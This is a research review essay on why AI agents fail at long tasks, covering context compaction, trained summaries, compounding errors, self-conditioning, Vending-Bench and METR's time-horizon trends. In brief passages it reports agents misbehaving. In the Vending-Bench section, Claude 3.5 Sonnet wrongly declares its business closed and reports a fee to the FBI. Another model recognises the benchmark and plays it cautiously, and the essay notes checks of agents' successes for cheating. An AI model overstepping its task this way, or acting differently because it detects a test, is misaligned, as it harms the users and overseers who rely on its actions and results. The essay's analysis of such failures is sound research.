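To see what went wrong, the researchers tested the four-step model at each stage of a 16-step workflow with all the earlier work done correctly, so earlier mistakes can't explain its errors. From the fifth step on, it chose the right action 50.4% of the time, about as often as if it had picked one of the two recipes at random. When they hid the contents of every table except those needed for the next step, it chose correctly 98.3% of the time. The model could do each step, but it could not tell which step came next when it saw more results than it had in training.

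Hiding the other tables also showed the model which ones mattered. To separate the two effects, the researchers named the relevant tables in a hint. With the hint, the model completed 7 of 20 workflows when it could see all the tables and 19 when the others were hidden. Input length does not seem to be the main problem either. Adding eight irrelevant tables to eight-step workflows more than quadrupled the length of the input, but completions fell only from 8 to 7 out of 20.

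Training at the right length was not always enough. In all three training runs, models trained on 16-step workflows with only the relevant tables visible completed all 50 test workflows in that form, but none when they could see every table. Success depended on whether the test situations matched those in training. This fits Myers and colleagues' proof, which requires the agent to be competent everywhere. Unfamiliar states also seem to explain Mamba-2's failures on long texts.

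Larger models may have less trouble. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with no training on these workflows completed 16 of 20 workflows that were 16 steps long, with all tables visible. Nie and colleagues did not test whether a model of that size would generalise to longer workflows after training only on four-step ones.

They did train the 27-billion-parameter model on ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments. After training only on short tasks, of up to 24 actions, it completed 26 of 30 attempts at short tasks but 5 of 30 at tasks of 41 to 100 actions. Some of the long tasks were different kinds of experiment, so length may not be the only reason for the drop. Training on a mixture of lengths made the model choose the expected next action 82% of the time instead of 70%, but it completed 27 of 90 attempts overall instead of 46.

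### Making a long task look short

A harness can make the late stages of a task look more like the early ones. The usual method is compaction, in which the agent summarizes its work so far when its context window is nearly full. The harness then starts a fresh context containing the summary, often with the last few exchanges. Chen and colleagues point out in *The Horizon Gap* that this lets an agent do a long task with a short context window.

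Suppose an agent reads a fact at token 10,000 and needs it at token 900,000. If it copies the fact into every summary, it never has to look back further than the start of the current context, so one long dependency becomes a series of short ones. The agent has to recognise what matters, write it down and continue from its own notes, and it can learn to do all of this in short episodes.

*Training Composer for longer horizons*, by Cassano and Rush, describes how this works in Composer, the coding model of the software company Cursor. In one test, Composer received the source code of the video game Doom and a JavaScript program that imitates a simple processor. It had to produce a version of the game that would run on the imitation processor and save each frame as a picture.

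Composer worked until its context reached a set length. The harness then inserted a request for a summary, and Composer thought about what to keep before condensing more than 100,000 tokens of work into about 1,000. The summary began with the goal and described what Composer had built, including its own small library of standard functions. It had written the library because the imitation processor numbered its basic operations in a non-standard way. Composer also listed errors it had fixed and warned that one of its changes to memory handling "can hide bugs".

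The last part described the unsolved problem. The picture file had never appeared, and the program had stopped after about 627 million instructions, at a point that meant something had triggered an abort. The first suggested step was to find out what, and the summary ended with the locations of the important files. Composer continued from these notes and solved the problem after 170 turns in all. To use the non-standard numbering later, it only had to look back to the summary, however long ago it had discovered the numbering.

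### Training agents to use their own notes

Reward training can improve a model's skill at writing summaries. In *MemAgent*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about long texts using a window of about 8,000 tokens. The model reads 5,000 tokens at a time and keeps a memory of at most 1,024 tokens, which it rewrites after each piece. At the end, it answers from the memory alone. Training applies the same reward to a correct answer and to every memory rewrite that led to it.

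The training texts were up to about 60,000 tokens long, or 12 pieces. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from a 14-billion-parameter MemAgent model and from a Qwen2.5 model of the same size with a million-token window.

| Length of text, in tokens | MemAgent | Qwen2.5 with a million-token window |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 80.5 | 60.2 |
| 112,000 | 81.3 | 50.0 |
| 448,000 | 79.7 | 8.6 |
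| 896,000 | 75.8 | 0.0 |
| 3.5 million | 71.1 | – |

The longest texts had about 700 pieces, nearly 60 times as many as in training. Even if forgetting caused the whole decline, the model must have lost a fact it needed in well under one in a thousand rewrites of its memory. Without reward training, the same reading method got much worse as texts grew longer. MemAgent's results are strong evidence against a ceiling set by the length of training examples, at least for this kind of task. But MemAgent is shown the question while it reads, so it can look for relevant facts.

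*Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar cycle for mathematics. Its four-billion-parameter model reasons for up to 16,000 tokens, writes a short summary, discards the reasoning and starts again from the problem and the summary. On problems from a 2025 competition, the model's accuracy rose from 40% with one round to nearly 70% with 512,000 tokens of reasoning, 32 times the length of a training stretch. The untrained model also improved over repeated rounds, but less. *QED-Nano* (2026) used the same method to train a small model to prove theorems. It kept each practice stretch short, while the reasoning as a whole ran to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

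Wu and colleagues got better results with summaries of at least two paragraphs than by recording only the answer or passing on all the previous reasoning. After reading a summary, the model most often checked the earlier result. Mathematics suits this method because the problem stays the same and the model can work out a lost result again.

Agents that change files and run programs are a harder test. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained two coding models to work through up to four context windows, with a summary between windows. The final result determined the reward for both the work and the summaries. The table gives the percentage of software problems solved in a sample of 200 from SWE-bench Verified, with summarising switched on for every test.

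| Reward training | GLM-4.7-Flash | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 59.8 |
| In a single window | 48.2 | 62.5 |
| Across summaries, rewarding only the work | 54.5 | 64.5 |
| Across summaries, rewarding the summaries too | 56.0 | 66.4 |

Single-window training had raised GLM-4.7-Flash's score from 47.3% to 52.5% when it worked in a single window, but with summaries the trained model did slightly worse than the untrained one. As in the table workflows, a skill learned in one kind of context did not reliably carry over to another. Li and colleagues also kept the same model for the coding work and changed only the model that wrote the summaries. Scores ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%, although there was only about one summary per problem.

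GLM-4.5-Air scored higher after training across summaries in windows of 80,000 tokens (66.4%) than after training and testing in a single window of 160,000 tokens (64.0%). The developers have since used training across summaries for a much larger model, GLM-5.2.

Commercial systems work over longer spans. In *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025), OpenAI describes the model as its first "natively trained" to work across several context windows, and says it stays coherent over millions of tokens. Cassano and Rush report that, on Cursor's own private benchmark, Composer's trained summaries led to half as many compaction errors as summaries produced with carefully written instructions, and used a fifth as many tokens.

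### What each summary loses

A summary of 1,000 tokens can't preserve everything in 100,000. *KVMem* (2026) gives a simple argument for why this matters. If C(H) is the summary of a history H, there can be two different histories with the same summary:

C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂.

Two different histories can have the same summary. If a later decision depends on the difference between them, the agent can't work out what to do from the summary alone. For example, suppose one supplier's last three deliveries were one, two and three days late, and another's were three, two and one days late. "The last three deliveries were late" describes both suppliers, but only the first is getting worse.

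Summaries lose exact numbers, exceptions and fine distinctions first, according to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026). The model can't recover these details from its context later because only the summary carries forward, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains. The agent can still recover them if it saved them in a file and later checks it.

Rules are especially likely to be lost in compaction. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), coding agents kept track of their goal and progress because they could reread their files, but the task's three rules existed only in the context. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. If every compaction had dropped a third of the remaining rules, roughly as the first did, fewer than 2% would have been left after ten, instead of about a third. A rule that gets into the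 first summary therefore seems much more likely to survive each later compaction than it was to survive the first.

Many benchmarks would miss a forgotten instruction because they check only whether the work is finished. An agent could fix a bug and pass every test, yet have forgotten an instruction not to change the customer database. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tests whether agents remember and follow such side constraints after their context is summarized.

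A harness can keep rules intact by copying them word for word into every new context, much as Liu and colleagues repeated the task in every piece of KLong's training records. CompactionRL instead copies only the last two exchanges exactly, so the user's original request appears in the new context only as part of the summary.

### Tasks that resist splitting

Software development is relatively easy to split into short stretches, because the files preserve most of the work and tests can show whether each part still functions.

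Splitting a long task into short ones is much harder when the agent can't tell what will matter later. An agent summarizing a shop's records is unlikely to mention the first late delivery. It could keep every delivery date in a file, but it would have to suspect a trend before looking for one. Similarly, in a negotiation, a customer's hesitation over one clause may matter three weeks later, and the agent's notes may be the only record of it.

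Other tasks are hard to split because the right subgoal depends on what comes much later. In the cyclist example, the waypoint is already on the best route. The chained maths problems list their steps, and the table workflows supply the correct recipe alongside a wrong one. None of these experiments tests whether a model can choose good subgoals for a year-long project. An agent that hires the cheapest contractor in March may meet every target for that month but have to replace the work in October. Short episodes that end in March would reward that choice.

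## Competing explanations for failure on long tasks

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never repairs a mistake, has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps. By step 69, half of its runs have failed. This can happen even if no step depends on distant information or rare patterns. A drop in success on long tasks is weak evidence for the data-limit hypothesis because ordinary errors would also cause one.

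### Errors that add up

If every step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *n* steps all succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. Success falls to a level *s* after

n = ln *s* / ln *p* steps.

For *s* = 50%, that is about 7 steps at 90% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws the optimistic conclusion from this formula that going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a score on short tasks but makes the feasible task ten times as long. So rapid growth in the length of tasks agents can do doesn't require any new long-range skill either.

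Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's tasks, which METR measures in human working time. He assumed a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of failing in the next minute of the task, for an agent that has not failed yet, is always the same. If *T* is the agent's 50% time horizon, its success rate on a task of length *t* is

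success = 2^(−t/T).

At a constant failure rate, an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. If T is the 50% horizon, the 80% horizon is T × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32 T, and the 99% horizon is about T/69. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio of these estimates is 0.25, which agrees with the predicted 0.32 within the margin of error.

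One would expect a constant hazard if a long task were a series of subtasks and the agent had to succeed at all of them. Ord took the fit as a hint that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20% of 12-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, they would have completed less than 1% of the 12-hour tasks.

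### Whether the hazard changes during a task

A slightly more general formula, the Weibull curve, lets the hazard change:

success = 2^(−(t/T)^k).

The hazard is constant when *k* = 1, falls as the task goes on when *k* is below 1, and rises when *k* is above 1. Ord abandoned the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after a new analysis of METR's data found *k* below 1 for every model. *k* was near 0.6 for most models and 0.37 for people.

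For an agent with a one-hour horizon, lowering *k* from 1 to 0.6 raises the predicted success rate on four-hour tasks from 6% to 20%. It also shortens the 80% horizon from 19 minutes to 9, and the 99% horizon from 52 seconds to 3. Ord warns that nobody knows the 99% horizon with any confidence, because a curve that fits the data slightly better than the Weibull gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long.

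If the strong form of the data-limit hypothesis is right, an agent should become more likely to fail as a task goes on, because it is running out of relevant experience. A falling hazard, meaning a risk of failure that declines during the task, would count against that hypothesis. However, Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's success curves can't establish a falling hazard, because they compare different tasks and never the same task at different lengths.

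Suppose half of all tasks, at every length, are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of eight hours. The agent's hazard is constant on each kind. Overall, it completes 45% of two-hour tasks and 36% of four-hour tasks. If the hazard were constant for the whole collection, it would complete only about 20% of four-hour tasks. The overall hazard seems to fall because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easy kind. Ord raised this possibility himself in a 2025 footnote.

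Zhao gets around the problem by comparing how often an agent succeeds in both of two runs of the same task with how often it succeeds in one run of a task of the same kind that is twice as long. If the hazard is constant, the two rates should be equal. If the hazard rises during a task, the agent should succeed less often at the longer task, and if the hazard falls, it should succeed more often.

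In two public releases of METR's data, Zhao found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in the older release, runs launched at different times suggested a rising hazard. The newer release gave the same result for three of the five strong models Zhao could test this way. But when Zhao split the newer data into tasks that METR had timed people doing and tasks with only estimated times, neither group showed a clear rise for any strong model.

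The method also relies on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, such as that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Even a real rise could mean only that human hours understate how much harder the longer tasks are for an agent. Zhao concludes that researchers need to run the same task many times at several lengths.

### Carrying out a plan that the prompt supplies

The main experiment by Sinha and colleagues comes close to that with a simple task. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "river" is −5, the total goes from 0 to 12 to 7. The prompt supplies the plan (which word comes next) and the knowledge (the numbers), so the model can fail only in execution. The hundredth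 step is no harder than the first, and the goal is clear throughout.

The researchers tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, and all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. When they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a steady accuracy of 99% would have taken 69 turns to fail that often. Larger models lasted longer, even though the task needs no extra knowledge.

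Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong.

One possible reason for the decline in accuracy was the growing context. Another was that models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, which the researchers call self-conditioning. To separate the two, they rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history contained no errors, the smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, so the longer context explained part of the decline. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect in this condition. But accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers increased, even for the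 largest models.

Scarce long-range data can't easily explain that result, because every version was the same length and only the errors differed. The training data might instead contain too few examples of recovery from repeated mistakes, and such examples can be short. Pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a record full of wrong sums probably continues with more wrong sums. Text in which someone makes forty mistakes in a row and then gets everything right must be quite unusual.

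Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. With their thinking mode on, accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reward training may have made the models favor correct answers over likely continuations, or that the models may have worked out each turn afresh because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the context. Asking models without reward training to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

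Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. GPT-5 with reasoning could add up to 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet with reasoning up to 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning up to 120. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

Two other remedies were less satisfactory. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped Gemma3 12B considerably, but a running total is ideal for this method because the model needs only the last answer. Telling models to recheck their earlier work helped the Gemma3 models at first, but filled their context windows sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly benefited from rechecking, partly because they made new arithmetic errors while doing it.

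To see whether self-conditioning matters outside arithmetic, the researchers reviewed failures that another team had annotated in three agent benchmarks. They judged that something like it was involved in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game). These figures are rough because someone had to judge from each annotation whether an earlier mistake had led to the later ones.

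### Breakdowns in the vending business

In the original Vending-Bench, models saw only the last 30,000 tokens of their history and had tools for keeping notes. If long inputs caused the breakdowns, sales should have stopped while this window was filling. Backlund and Petersson compared the day sales stopped with the day the window filled for nine models, and the table shows five of them.

| Model | Average day on which sales stopped | Average day on which the window was full |
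|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |

Across all nine models the correlation was only 0.167. Nine averages are too few to rule out a moderate link, but a separate test supported the same conclusion. Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini context windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with the larger windows, which let it see more of its past.

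A small misunderstanding usually caused the breakdown. The agent read the expected delivery date in an email and tried to stock the machine on the morning of that day, before the goods had arrived. When it got an error message, a person would probably have checked the storeroom again that afternoon, but the agent concluded that something was badly wrong. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that the business had closed, then reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

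The facts the agent misread were only a few messages apart, so a weak grasp of distant text is a poor explanation for the original mistake. The failure to recover looks more like self-conditioning, since the agent kept rereading its own alarmed messages, but Backlund and Petersson did not test this by removing those messages. Some runs did recover. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up early on, but hundreds of messages later it inferred from the date on an old email that the goods had arrived, and began selling again.

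The best models no longer collapse in this way. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a full year, over which a model produces 60 to 100 million tokens on average. The top models use their tools at a steady rate throughout, with no sign of getting worse. GPT-6 Astra leads, turning $500 into an average of $15,515. GPT-6 Sol made $14,428, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Vending-Bench 2 also has better tools for notes and reminders than the original, which may account for some of the improvement but can't account for all of it, because the tenth-placed model had the same tools and made less than half as much as GPT-6 Astra.

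Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year, four times GPT-6 Astra's result. The successful models differ from the others partly in how well they negotiate and find cheap suppliers, skills that depend more on business sense than on memory.

Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth because it was too cautious. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the model recognised the benchmark, recalled details from the original paper, and suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were part of the test. It also placed only small orders, so it never got wholesale prices. A researcher who saw only the final balance could easily mistake this caution for a failure to stay coherent.

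### Five hypotheses

*5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks* is a short post by someone with experience at METR, who describes it as very quickly written. It assumes that developers train models on more short tasks than long ones, but treats this as how the problem arose and focuses on which features of long tasks cause current models to fail.

One hypothesis is that models do worse on longer tasks because these tasks are less well defined. A one-minute programming task might be to write a ten-line function, which is easy to check. An eight-hour task involves design choices that are harder to score. A month-long task may require talking to the people who want the software, or writing code that others can maintain. If models lack judgement, or "taste", they will do worse on longer tasks even if length itself doesn't impair their performance.

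Another explanation is that long tasks need more specialised knowledge. Many of METR's longer tasks are difficult problems in cryptography or machine learning. The author doubts that this explains much of METR's results, since models seem to know these fields well, but thinks it could matter more for work in general.

The post also accepts random errors that add up over many steps as part of the explanation. It objects to a simple model with a constant failure rate, because the measured rate falls as tasks go on. Zhao's argument greatly weakens that objection, but another remains. A model's time horizon differs between fields, and the number of steps alone can't explain why.

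The data-limit hypothesis is closest to the suggestion that long tasks put models in unfamiliar situations. A model whose reward training used short tasks may have little experience of a context filled with millions of tokens of its own output. It may then become less competent in general, or make a few errors and start to imitate them. The experiments by Sinha and colleagues separate these two effects for sums, but according to the post, simple versions of this hypothesis will probably fail as well.

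The last hypothesis, which the author thinks people neglect, is that models manage time and resources badly. A model can write a simple function in one go, but to get the best result from an eight-hour machine-learning experiment, it has to decide how much time and compute to spend on each idea and when to abandon one. Models are poor at estimating how long their own work takes, and they often persist with an approach that is failing.

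Scarce training data could cause several of these weaknesses. For example, a model may be bad with time because it has never had to work to a deadline. But then the remedy would be practice with deadlines, which a developer could provide in ten-minute tasks. The data-limit hypothesis is the more specific claim that the practice itself has to be long.

### What each explanation predicts

Changing one factor at a time makes the explanations easier to tell apart. The table lists the results each one predicts.

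| Explanation | Add longer training data | Clear past errors from the context | Supply notes | Keep the length, make the task clearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long spans are rare in training | Large gain | Little change | Gain, if notes bring distant facts closer | Little change |
| Independent errors at each step | Gain only if single steps improve | Little change | Little change | Gain only if single steps get easier |
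| Self-conditioning | Gain if the data include recoveries | Large gain | Gain if the notes leave out the errors | Little change |
| Unclear goals and weak judgement | Gain if the data show good judgement | Little change | Little change | Large gain |
| Missing expertise | Gain if the data cover the field | Little change | Gain if the notes contain the expertise | Little change |
| Poor management of time | Gain if the data involve real limits | Little change | Gain if the notes track time spent | Little change |

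Researchers have tried longer training data more often than any other remedy, but when it helps, it is hard to tell what had caused the failures, because a model can learn nearly everything in the first column of the table from long records. A fair test has to compare long records with the same amount of short data. Nie and colleagues did this with their table workflows, and only the model trained on 16-step workflows could complete any of that length. That result favours the data-limit hypothesis, but the model trained on four-step workflows did about as well once the researchers hid the irrelevant tables.

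The running-totals experiment is the only controlled test of clearing past errors, and clearing them made a large difference to models that answered without reasoning. The same test would be harder to run on a software project, because an agent sometimes needs the record of a failed attempt to avoid repeating it.

Notes and trained summaries have let agents handle much longer tasks and texts, as MemAgent did with texts of millions of tokens. This fits the explanation in the first row of the table, but it also fits self-conditioning, since a summary usually drops failed attempts along with other details. Nobody has yet distinguished the two explanations by giving one group of agents notes with only the facts and another group the same notes plus the earlier wrong conclusions.

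We have the least evidence about the effect of making a task clearer while keeping its length fixed. Models failed at keeping running totals even though the task was perfectly clear, so clarity alone isn't enough to prevent failure. Nie and colleagues gave their model a hint about which tables mattered, and it did better on some workflows, so clearer instructions solved part of the problem. But those workflows were already well defined. For a month-long project, an expert would have to write down every requirement in advance, and would make many of the difficult decisions in doing so. If the agent then did better, it would be hard to tell whether the task had become clearer or the expert had done part of the work.

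## Task-length trends and what they imply for forecasts

AI agents can now complete much longer tasks than they used to. According to METR, the best agents in early 2025 had about an even chance of completing a software task that takes a human expert an hour. By November 2026, that length had grown to about a working week. If scarce data limits how long agents can stay coherent, this growth should eventually flatten. To judge whether it has, we need to know what METR's numbers measure and how accurate they are.

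### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark automatically. Skilled professionals try to complete them as fast as they can, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. When nobody has tried or completed a task, a researcher estimates the time. Each agent then attempts every task several times, and staff check suspicious successes for cheating.

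METR then fits a curve to each agent's results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a formula that simplifies to

success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here *t* is the length of the task in human time, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

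Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model in March 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which gives a gentle slope, with β about 0.6. The curve predicts that the model will succeed on 40% of 24-hour tasks and fail on 9% of 15-minute ones.

A 50% success rate is an average, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

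The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent runs. Running time would be a poor measure because an agent stuck in a loop for three days would score higher than one that finished in ten minutes. Good agents also take fewer actions than people, and often write code in one go that a person would build up in steps. An agent with a one-week horizon may therefore never have stayed coherent for close to a week, which limits what we can infer from the trend about the data-limit hypothesis.

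### Three estimates of the trend

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, used 170 tasks and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and found faster recent growth. METR updated its estimate again on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal, the update puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, and recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

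| METR's estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 6.9 times |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) | 17 times |
| November 2026 | Recent models | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Most of the difference between the seven-month and four-month doubling times comes from looking at a later period. When METR combined its January results with the old figures for the earliest models, the doubling time since 2019 was still seven months. The choice of tasks also matters. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 days on the new ones. The new set lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

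*WeirdML Time Horizons*, a separate series that uses different kinds of task, covers June 2023 to February 2026, and a single curve fits it very well. A language model estimated how long the tasks would take humans, so the series is stronger evidence for steady growth than for any particular horizon.

### How uncertain the horizons are

Uncertainty is greatest for the longest tasks. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that take at least eight hours, METR had timed people on only five. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set, which contained no task longer than 30 hours. The November update added longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of their human times are estimates too, so "about a working week" is a rough figure.

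METR's analysis suggests that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, and 80% of single timed attempts are within a factor of three. METR has probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks with the longest labels, because a task is more likely to be labeled as one of the longest if the error in its estimate is upward. A rough correction for this noise lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, although METR can't rule out a correction anywhere from zero to 60%.

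Results on very short tasks can change the estimate for long ones. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if the model had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though this assumed better performance than the model's real results. Its occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and without them the curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the horizon to about seven hours, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a handful of them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks.

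The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. If METR had labelled every task twice as long as it really is, every horizon would double but the doubling time would not change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking account of people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, since an average of successful times leaves out those who struggled.

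If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, its time estimates for the longest tasks would be too short for a typical expert, and the true horizon would have grown faster than its chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

Fithian (2026) raises a different problem in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*: equal proportional increases in human time may not be equal increases in difficulty for an AI. He dropped METR's assumption of a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, and instead estimated the shape of the relation from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range the relation was close to a straight line. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both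 are tenfold increases.

If models' underlying ability grew steadily, their task lengths would rise quickly through the flat stretch and then appear to slow down beyond 30 minutes, even with no ceiling. METR's estimates instead grew faster on the part of the scale where each doubling is harder. They rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling about every five and a half months. They then rose to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling in under four months.

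### Expensive tasks and judgment

Human time is also an awkward measure for open-ended work, where there is always a better result to find. METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon" for such work, the amount of spending beyond which a person would be better value than an agent. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial in which agents had to speed up a program that contestants had already improved 78 times. METR estimated that human experts would need about 16 hours, or $2,500 of work, for each further 1% of speed. Six models could spend up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons were between zero and $3,300.

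In this trial a computer could measure every result, so a lack of feedback can't explain the agents' modest gains. People spent most of their time on ideas that failed. This kind of work takes a long time because good ideas are rare, and an agent that generated poor ideas would do badly no matter how well it remembered the earlier ones.

The November update also included tasks that computers can't score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff scored new AI evaluations designed by models and considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR did find some progress, rating the designs of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. There are only a few of these tasks, and Matt Putz,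 who co-wrote the update, expects that trends in hard-to-verify work will remain difficult to establish.

The obvious explanation is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer immediately. A model that chooses a research direction may get no feedback for a year, and even then people may dispute whether the choice was good. Training data for such judgments is therefore scarce, but the missing data doesn't necessarily have to be long. A person can read and score a philosophical argument in less than a month, so training models on philosophical arguments would require good graders rather than long episodes.

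### What companies report about real work

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A second OpenAI report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), estimates that agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Success also varied greatly with the type of work. Agents failed at 75% of the tasks that involved writing code for running models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

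The investor and author Ramez Naam thinks such data show that the famous charts are misleading. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he puts the 80% horizon for real research work at about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. METR's chart suggests horizons of roughly six and nine hours for the same models, or 41 and 33 times as long. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario published in 2025, implies horizons more than 110 times as long as the companies' figures. Naam also finds that real horizons grew much more slowly between June and October than either METR's chart or *AI 2027* would predict.

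The horizons of nine and 16 minutes are so short largely because they require 80% success. If agents at OpenAI completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, their 50% horizon was probably a little over two hours. An 80% horizon of 16 minutes is about a ninth of that, close to the ratio of one to ten for Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks. Success at OpenAI thus seems to fall with task length at about the usual rate, but with much shorter horizons. Even the 50% horizon is well under a tenth of a working week.

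OpenAI's other figures fit less well with the claim of slow growth. If the slope in March was also like that of Opus 4.6, a rise from 23% to 46% at a fixed task length would mean that the 50% horizon had grown nearly sixfold in seven months. A doubling time of 3.6 months would give just under fourfold growth. This calculation uses a slope from a different set of tasks, and the mix of work at OpenAI may have changed. Still, it suggests that four months of 80% horizons are too little evidence for a general slowdown.

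Naam responds to three objections. One is that his expected time horizons are converted from each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than measured by METR. An error in the conversion would change the size of the gap, but only an enormous error could remove a gap of more than thirtyfold.

Another possibility is that Anthropic's agents are far ahead of those at OpenAI and Google. Outsiders can't check this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could speed up other developers.

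The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Researchers often ask for things that turn out not to work, and a failure then reveals little about the agent. If 15% of the tasks at a given length are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Impossible tasks would shorten an 80% horizon a great deal but a 50% horizon much less, so they can't easily explain the gap at 50%.

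METR had also warned that its tasks are self-contained and that its human times are those of someone new to the project, like a freelancer. An employee who knows the code would be faster, so the same task would count as shorter if measured by an employee's time. METR also cautioned that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, and that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

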